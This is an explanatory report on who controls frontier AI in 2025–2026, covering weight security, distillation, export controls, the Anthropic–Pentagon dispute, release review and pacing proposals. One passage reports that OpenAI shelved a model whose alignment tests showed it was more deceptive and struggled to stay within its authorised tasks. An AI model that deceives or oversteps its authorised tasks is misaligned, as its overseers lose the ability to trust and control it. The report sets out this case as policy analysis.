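Developers protect weights by keeping few copies, limiting which employees can access them and monitoring outgoing data. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it required two people to authorise access to the weights and began to limit how much data could leave the systems that store them. Such a limit works because weights are much larger than most files an employee has reason to send.

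AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) gives the text of an American export rule from January 2025, since withdrawn. The rule required certain data centres to work out how much data each connection to the model weights needed to send, and to cap it at that amount. If the weights could leak through a connection in six months or less, the connection had to be a narrow API that did only a defined job. Sending a 2-terabyte file in six months takes about one megabit a second. If a chatbot sends 100,000 users 50 tokens a second each, at four bytes a token, its answers add up to 20 megabytes a second, enough to carry out the whole file in 28 hours. A cap on traffic therefore can't protect a popular model unless the servers are also unable to send anything except answers.

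In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND defined five security levels by the attackers a developer should be able to withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable state hacking services, and level 5 those services' top-priority operations. The report identified 38 attack methods, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

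The levels are now widely used in the field, but level 5 is still a goal. The institute's task force is working on how to reach it without making research unbearably slow. A first standard for level 5 concentrates on buildings, hardware purchases and staff skills, because developers have to plan these years ahead. The think tank IFP has proposed a national effort to reach level 5. Everyday practice has sometimes been far more relaxed. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions developers whose researchers still had weights on their laptops.

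In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapted the scheme to the know-how behind a model, with five new levels and 44 attack methods. Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a spy may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen to get it. Unlike a rival with the weights, a rival with only the know-how still has to pay for a training run.

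### Learning from the answers

Someone who can't get a model's weights can still train a second model, the student, on the answers of the first, the teacher. This is called distillation. In the original form of the method, the developer uses the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word, and trains the student to reduce −Σ *t* log *s*, where *t* is the teacher's probability for a word, *s* is the student's, and the sum runs over all words. This sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

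An API usually returns only the text. If the teacher would continue a sentence with "doctor" 70% of the time and "physician" 25% of the time, a single answer shows only one word, not the percentages. The student needs many answers to learn what the full probabilities would have shown at once. But it can still learn useful habits this way, such as how to break a mathematics problem into steps. Protecting the file doesn't prevent this, because the file never moves, so the developer has to look for customers who ask suspiciously many systematic questions.

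The best-known dispute began in January 2025, when OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen signs of distillation by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In *Beyond Export Controls*, May (2025) describes distillation as one of the ways DeepSeek got around American restrictions. In documents accompanying a *Nature* paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained its R1 model on OpenAI's answers, although the web pages it had collected contained some text generated by OpenAI's models. Both accounts could be partly true, and outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing DeepSeek's training data.

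In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each answer was 1,000 tokens, that is 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. At $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost $240,000. So distillation on this scale can't replace the first and most expensive stage of training, but it may be a cheap source of material for post-training, where developers use much less data.

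Dario Amodei made a similar estimate in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, writing that distillation doesn't let China equal or overtake the United States but can bring its best models to within a few months of the American ones. Anthropic loses money if he is right, so he has a financial interest in the subject as well as evidence about it. About ten days earlier, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which within a day took first place from Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for building web pages, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). That result doesn't show whether Moonshot distilled anything, because a distilled model can beat the model it learned from at a particular task if its developer adds good data and training of its own.

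Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. Someone who opens accounts under false names to do this has broken a contract and perhaps committed fraud, but they don't hold the original model's weights. They get a different model with different faults, which may lack abilities that their prompts didn't cover.

### If the developer deletes its own copy

In late October 2026 the French developer Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). If Mistral then deleted all its copies, people who had downloaded the model could still use it, and Mistral would have to get a copy from one of them to hold the weights again.

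In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published a model called WizardLM-2 and took it down almost at once because they had skipped a required safety test. Users who had already downloaded the model put it back online.

After a deletion like this, each holder decides what to do with their own copy, and no one controls the model as a whole. Several other parties can make a holder's copy more or less useful.

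The licence matters most to holders who can be sued. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 carry the MIT licence, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models carry Apache 2.0. Both licences allow almost any use, including commercial use, and the Apache licence is expressly irrevocable. The developer can put stricter terms on its next model but can't withdraw the permission it has given. Meta's Llama licences give the developer more control by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Meta can enforce that requirement against a large competitor, but it would have little hope of enforcing a ban on harmful uses against someone it can't identify.

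A permissive licence removes one source of dependence for a government. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run gpt-oss on classified machines without an outside connection, a relationship with OpenAI or a usage policy to negotiate. The paper concludes that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use can't arise when the government controls the weights. This is right about usage policies, but OpenAI published those weights in August 2025, and a military that wants the best model of late 2026 still has to negotiate with whoever controls it.

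Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face decide how easy it is to find a model. If a platform removes a model, new users have more trouble getting it, but people who already have it keep their copies. Mistral released some of its first models as torrents, which users download from one another, so there was no central host that a court could order to stop. A platform can also help users check that they have the right file by showing its hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters even one weight. Once the official page is gone, users have to agree on which hash is correct.

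Cloud companies have more power over the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at two bytes each would need 30 of the 192-gigabyte processors described above. Most organisations would rent these processors from a cloud company, which could cut them off. They could then take the same weights to a competitor, which an API customer of a closed model can't do. Chip suppliers' influence is slower, because they can stop a holder from buying more machines, but the machines it already has will keep running the model.

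On 1 December 2026, Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. By releasing the weights, Amazon gave up control over who uses Ergo, but it can still sell computing to its users, many of whom will probably choose Amazon's cloud.

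The developer's most durable power is its control over the next version. It has the staff, the training data and the records of what went wrong last time, none of which come with the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. Someone who holds the weights but gets no new releases may therefore fall noticeably behind within a year or two, even though the old model works as well as before.

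### Export controls on weights

A state has the best chance of controlling weights before the first copy leaves the developer. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued what would have been the first American export controls on weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. A new entry on the control list, 4E091, covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

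BIS did not restrict published weights. As National Law Review explains, the entry also excluded any closed model that had used less training compute than the most advanced published one. If a developer published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence. The reasoning was that restricting a model achieves little when a stronger one is freely available. But compute is only a rough guide to capability, so a foreign developer could in principle have loosened American controls by publishing a large, inefficient model.

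The text in AGORA shows that BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreigners trained abroad, if the data centre used controlled American chips. It relaxed the controls for companies based in certain friendly countries if they stored the weights securely. It didn't forbid giving foreigners access to a model through an API.

The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have burdened American companies and treated dozens of countries as second-tier, and promised a replacement. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the laws behind the rule remained in force. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used those laws to require Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos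 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person anywhere. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time.

The 2025 rule controlled the file containing the model weights. The letter to Anthropic also treated using a model through an API as an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law allows this. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released". Fable users see the model's answers but never its weights. The government might reply that distillation makes the answers as good as the weights. The essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable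 form of a program. Skilled people can work backwards from object code to the original source code, yet the rules exclude it from this kind of export. The comparison is good and, if anything, understates the point, because distillation doesn't recover the original weights at all. Handing over the weights probably would be a release, so the government has a stronger legal basis for controlling the weights than for controlling API access.

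On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies that explicitly distinguish between model files and services. The draft bans the export of some of these technologies, including the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Others are "restricted", so exporters need a licence. Rong (2026), in the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*, explains that a large model's core technology is restricted if training took at least 10^26 FLOP, if the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if the model ranks among the world's top ten.

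| Model | Condition it meets | Published weights? | Effect of the draft, in Rong's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | More than 2 trillion parameters | Yes | Exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion parameters | Yes, in an open version | Open version exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Top-ten ranking (1.6 trillion parameters) | Yes | Exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion parameters | No | Restricted |

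The exemption covers technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The draft counts installing an unpublished restricted model on machines abroad, or transferring the rights to one, as an export, but not using a Chinese model through an app, a website or an API. Rong traces the concern partly to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before Beijing blocked the deal in April 2026.

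On a natural reading, the exemption covers only technology that is already public, so the first release of an open model would count as an export of restricted technology. If Moonshot uploaded a new model with 3 trillion parameters to Hugging Face, an American platform, the upload would be restricted, even though the model would be exempt once it was public. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which supports this reading, because an exempt release would need no licence. Since 16 October exporters have also had to register some transfers in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). If the draft becomes law in this form, Chinese officials will be able to approve or delay each leading open release.

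They may approve nearly all of them. In July Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi also asked for security and controllability in the same speech, and concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Two weeks before the draft, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models would not stay freely downloadable.

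The top-ten condition gives whoever compiles the ranking some power over Chinese exports. A model may also drop out of the top ten while its developer is still waiting for a licence.

American proposals since the withdrawal have instead aimed to keep foreign weights out. In the summer of 2026 some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Technology companies replied on 24 July with a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which compares open weights to the open-source software that runs most of the internet. Amodei opposed a ban too, and asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models,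 open or closed. In October China's commerce ministry objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

### Should governments restrict publication?

The case for restricting the publication of the most capable weights can be put in four steps:

1. Some models give serious help to people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks.
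2. Publishing such a model makes misuse more likely than offering it through an API.
3. The extra harm outweighs what publication does for defenders, researchers and competition.
4. A restriction would keep these abilities from the people who would misuse them.

Testing should determine whether a given model is dangerous, and the answer will differ from model to model. Amodei and the companies behind the letter could agree on that much. A rule covering all open weights would restrict thousands of models that would not help an attacker.

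The claim that publication adds risk is the best supported of the four, since the developer can't recall published weights, monitor their use or keep the safeguards in place. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) answers that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. This is a fair point about the user's own security, since a bank that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send customer data to anyone. But it doesn't address the risk that another user will use the same model to attack a third party.

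People disagree more about whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Amodei objects to the letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter may be right about software, because a model that finds a flaw can often help repair it, and the repair can reach millions of computers in days. In biology, he expects attackers to have the advantage because vaccines take years to develop and distribute. The two cases suggest that the rules should depend on what a model can do. Tech Policy Press takes a middle position. It calls a ban a terrible idea but insists that developers of open models, like other developers, should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

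The argument is weakest on enforcement. A July 2026 essay in Lawfare recounts that, the day after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could download it from anywhere. If one country forbids publication and another publishes an equally dangerous model four months later, the restriction has only delayed access by four months. That delay may be useful if defenders spend it repairing software, but it is much less protection than the ban seems to offer. Schiffer (2026) goes further in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, arguing that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI.

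A ban on American companies using Chinese weights would do even less for safety because, as Amodei notes, the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Checking the identity of everyone who downloads a model would be more targeted, but Just Security objects that this would destroy the openness that makes such models useful and do little about misuse at home. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares weights to encryption software, which spreads instantly, and contrasts them with centrifuges, which inspectors can count. It recommends shifting more control to hardware while keeping safety tests before release. Those tests are the strongest remaining part of the original argument, since they apply while the developer still has the only copy.

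Even an effective restriction might violate free speech. In 2000 a US appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption programs, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because no person composes them and nobody can read them as text, although researchers publish them to share their results. Existing export rules exempt published software, an exception that Harvard Law Review links to First Amendment values.

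Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. American courts have required censors in other fields to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow prompt review by a judge. A licensing office under those rules could still stop a dangerous release, but it couldn't leave an application unanswered for a year. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive political publications from abroad. Users of a Chinese model could try to rely on that decision to challenge an import ban, even if the model's developer had no rights in an American court.

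Restrictions also affect countries that had no part in making them. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from October 2026, treats China's draft as a possible shift away from the country's long support for open models, and asks what that would mean for AI sovereignty. An index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China lists 50 that build language models, 40 of which disclose their method. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by consensusdrift, one of the index's authors, reports that 19 of the 40 build on an existing open-weight model and four more combine that with training from scratch. More than half of the 40 therefore rely at least partly on weights that somebody else chose to publish. The city government of Rio de Janeiro, for example, built its model on Alibaba's Qwen.

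Some writers think this reliance is already a mistake. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europe would exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically. A September 2026 essay in Lawfare compares these models to the cheap telecom equipment that Chinese companies supplied to countries such as Ethiopia, which then found it slow and difficult to bring in a competitor. The essay adds that free weights are useless without the technology around them.

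The comparison holds for the surrounding technology but less well for the weights. A telecom supplier can stop sending spare parts, whereas Rio can run its copy of Qwen for as long as it has machines. China could withhold the next version, and Rio would then have to rebuild its work on a model from someone else. Mistral Large 4 and Ergo make that switch easier than it would have been a few months earlier, as long as the French and American governments keep allowing such releases.

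## Who decides on release and use

When a developer keeps a model's weights to itself, it usually, but not always, decides which outsiders, if any, may use the model and for what. In June 2026 Anthropic held the weights of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but needed a licence from the Commerce Department to offer the models to foreigners. Anthropic also had a contractual say over uses of the American military's version of Claude, though it could neither see nor stop those uses.

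### What a developer can do on its own

Developers often release a powerful model in stages, first to their own staff, then to evaluators and chosen partners, and finally to the public. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing, and that OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. When a model is good at hacking, a staged release is meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers get the same tool. If partners repaired 3% of the remaining flaws each day, they would fix about 60% in 30 days and 94% in 90 days. Partners also get a better tool than competitors who are left out, so whoever chooses the partners has some commercial power.

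A developer can also withhold a model it had planned to release. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

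Anthropic went further that month and paused the general release of all new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the software that detects attempts at misuse. This delayed some launches (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Such decisions cost money, which is some evidence that the companies take their own standards seriously. But each company wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and it could reverse that decision without anyone else's approval. Keeping a model from the public also doesn't prevent the developer's staff from using it.

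Once a model is available, the developer can restrict its use by training it to refuse some requests, running safeguards that detect and block harmful activity, and making customers agree to a usage policy. The first two methods act on the model's behaviour, while the policy relies on customers to comply.

Developers also limit access by country. In September 2025 Anthropic, which already refused customers in China, extended the ban to companies more than half owned by firms based there or in other unsupported regions. Customers can evade such limits by lying about who and where they are. Anthropic says Chinese developers got around its limits with 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

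A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the Commerce Department's letter. This is the developer's most reliable power because customers never had the weights, but it cuts off careful users as well as careless ones.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested how well a usage policy can constrain a powerful customer. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. The policy allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the policy "a purely contractual limit", because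 Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. A safeguard in Claude Gov scored requests for risk, but it couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't read the scores.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it did not, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with the first.

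After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

The department relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged its actions in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's decision under the other law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk.

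Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to take it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

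A usage policy gives a developer little power over a customer that can easily buy elsewhere, and in practice the department has mostly got its way. Anthropic did not change its terms, and the department planned to stop using its products by 30 September. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* notes that even the California ruling left the department free to change suppliers. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors and that none of them had raised such concerns.

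The government's supporters say that the military cannot plan around a supplier's conditions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty such conditions create. But Anthropic did not run Claude Gov and could not refuse a request in the middle of an operation, which weakens his case. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic could still build new refusals into a later version, as could any supplier of a closed model, whatever its contract says about lawful use. A department worried about this needs a second supplier or its own weights.

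### How officials came to choose the partners

Until the summer of 2026, developers chose who got early access to their models. Executive Order 14409, signed in June, invited them to let the government help choose. On 17 July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the administration was dictating who got access to frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In Constantin's account of the report, the government had to approve the Glasswing and Daybreak access lists through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary, and has denied that it approves releases. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its release of another model, GPT-5.6.

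The account of two unnamed people is weak evidence, but the messages naming trusted partners, which the government later refused to release, support part of it. The names came from the developers' customer lists, so developers may have proposed partners and officials approved or rejected them. Officials would then still make the final decision, but with less control than CNBC's word "dictating" suggests.

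The voluntary framework finished in August reportedly exempts open-weight models. A developer that disliked the government's choice of partners could avoid the review by publishing its weights, though few would give away their best model for that reason. Conner also asks whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments, a question the unpublished framework leaves open.

President Trump announced a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force commissioned a study of AI risks at its first meeting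 and discussed no new laws or rules. The force builds on an accord that AI executives had signed with the president, who called the accord "morally binding".

The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memorandum justifying Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, is building the reporting system. After the California ruling, he announced that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Developers will know about the memorandum and the announcement when Michael makes requests they can legally refuse.

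### Can a voluntary scheme be a licence?

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs US federal agencies, uses "licence" for almost any form of official permission, including an approval or a registration. But in ordinary use, the word implies that the law forbids an activity without permission, and that an authority decides who gets permission and can punish those who go ahead without it. A fair licensing system also has known criteria and a way to appeal.

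| Element | The American arrangement in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The law forbids release without permission | Not under the order; export law did so for foreign users of two Anthropic models |
| Officials decide case by case | Reportedly yes for early access; less clear for general release |
| Officials can punish a release without permission | Not under the order, but they have other powers over the company |
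| Developers know the criteria | Participants have seen the framework, though it reportedly leaves key terms vague |
| A developer can appeal | Not under the order |

The White House has the better legal argument, since a developer that skips the review doesn't violate the order. The June letter to Anthropic did require a licence, but under export law and only for supplying foreigners.

Those who call the scheme a licence have a better argument about how companies behave. A developer saves money by cooperating whenever the expected cost of retaliation is greater than the cost of cooperating. In its lawsuit, Anthropic presented evidence that the government's actions could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. If retaliation would cost a developer $2 billion and cooperating means a 30-day delay that costs $50 million, cooperating is cheaper whenever the chance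 of retaliation is above 2.5%. Officials wouldn't have to threaten anyone, because other developers have seen what happened to Anthropic.

Companies may also cooperate because they get expert testing at public expense, and some want government review. Anthropic has asked for compulsory tests, so its participation is poor evidence of coercion. The treatment of a developer that released a covered model over official objections would be better evidence, but no developer appears to have tried this.

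On the public evidence, the scheme seems to work much like a licence for early access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities, but not for releasing a model to the public. Developers might prefer a real licence, since they could demand a decision by a deadline, ask for reasons and go to court.

### A government power to stop training

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government power to "block or deter" releases that carry a serious danger of catastrophe. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts the company's proposal with a plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier, under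 which an evaluator could not block a deployment.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) extended the proposal in November. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The law he outlines has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole.

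Under this outline, an agency could stop a training run as well as a release. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this "close to a license to train". The agency would step in when a model's capabilities passed a threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this trigger to a limit on compute because it rewards companies for making their models safer. He also wants a defined administrative process, so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret.

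Stopping a training run is harder to justify than stopping a release, because nobody can test the finished model when the run begins. An agency would have to rely on forecasts or test unfinished versions during training. But if it waited for the finished model, someone could steal the model or the developer's own staff could start using it before the agency acted.

The speed limit would make developers wait a fixed time before using a new frontier model to improve future models. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose the next model needs 180 days of research at the current pace, and the new model multiplies that pace by *s*. With a wait of *w* days, the work takes *w* + (180 − *w*)/*s* days.

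| Wait | Research twice as fast | Research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

The two-week wait matters most if AI becomes extremely good at research. However fast the new model works, the next one can't be ready before the wait ends, unless older models can do all the work by then. If AI speeds up research only modestly, a two-week wait makes little difference.

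Anthropic has adopted a two-week wait for itself, as an experiment that it may extend. It has also delayed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation to the pressure to keep up with competitors. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) finds the commitment hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models would lead to the dangerous level, so the waits would add at most 84 days. This is a fair criticism of a voluntary wait, and it also supports a law, since a company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up, and American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

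### Limits agreed among developers

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggest measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. The Next Web reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

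Parekh points out that the proposal includes no waiting period, enforcement or role for government. Developers could adopt it faster than Congress could pass a law, and they know the technology best. But each would gain by breaking the agreement while the others kept it. If five companies each had an independent 90% chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all five would is 59%. Competitors that agree to hold back products may also violate antitrust law, so even a private agreement might need the government's help.

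### Capture, speed and knowledge

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase usually means that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control, often by keeping out their competitors. Sacks has a point about costs, because if compliance costs $50 million a year, it takes 0.5% of a $10 billion budget but 10% of a $500 million one. Anthropic would also lose less by slowing down if the law made its rivals slow down too.

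Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge of regulatory capture well. Companies that want a friendly regulator to protect them usually ask for one national rule and a shield against lawsuits. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The agency could still be captured later, because it would need experts and most of them work for the developers.

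A regulator might also be too slow and know too little. Amodei himself wrote in June that policy "moves very slowly" while AI advances rapidly. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was on the leaderboards in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so a 90-day review of each would take longer than the gap between them. The developer has also worked with the model for months before an official sees it. Officials who can't judge the evidence will either approve whatever they are given or block safe models along with dangerous ones.

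An agency's lack of knowledge is easier to fix than its lack of speed. The agency only has to be able to tell when a developer's evidence doesn't support the developer's conclusion, as METR could with Anthropic's risk report. It can do this without understanding the model better than the developer does. Officials may also know things the company doesn't, such as which attacks a foreign intelligence service is preparing.

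A law could set a deadline for the agency's review and specify what happens if the agency misses it. If the developer may then go ahead, the public bears the risk of a slow review, and an understaffed agency will let dangerous models through. If the developer has to keep waiting, it bears the burden of the delay, and officials can block a model by doing nothing.

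## Who controls compute

A developer with permission to release a model still needs machines to train and run it, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the machines they use. Control of compute is split among the companies that make the chips, the companies that own them, the countries that host them, the customers that rent them, and the governments with legal power over where they go.

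### Five positions

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Google's and Amazon's designs provide much of the rest. These companies mostly design chips and pay others to manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

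Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most, largely because it designs its own chips. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's 8-bit operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Companies that own AI chips often don't use them themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. According to Epoch AI's estimates of use, a large portion of Google's compute isn't available to its own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google rents out many chips and uses many for other products. Anthropic trains Claude partly on chips owned by Google, a competitor. Google could hurt Anthropic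 by not renewing a contract, but it would lose a very large customer.

The United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025, and China 15%, according to Epoch AI. A newer estimate gives the United States 72% and China about 10%, but it uses customs records and covers chips added since 2022, so the two estimates don't show that China's share fell. Most countries host very little compute. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (Cruzes, 2026) summarises a census of public cloud regions that divides the world into a "Compute North" able to develop AI, a "Compute South" equipped mainly to run finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity.

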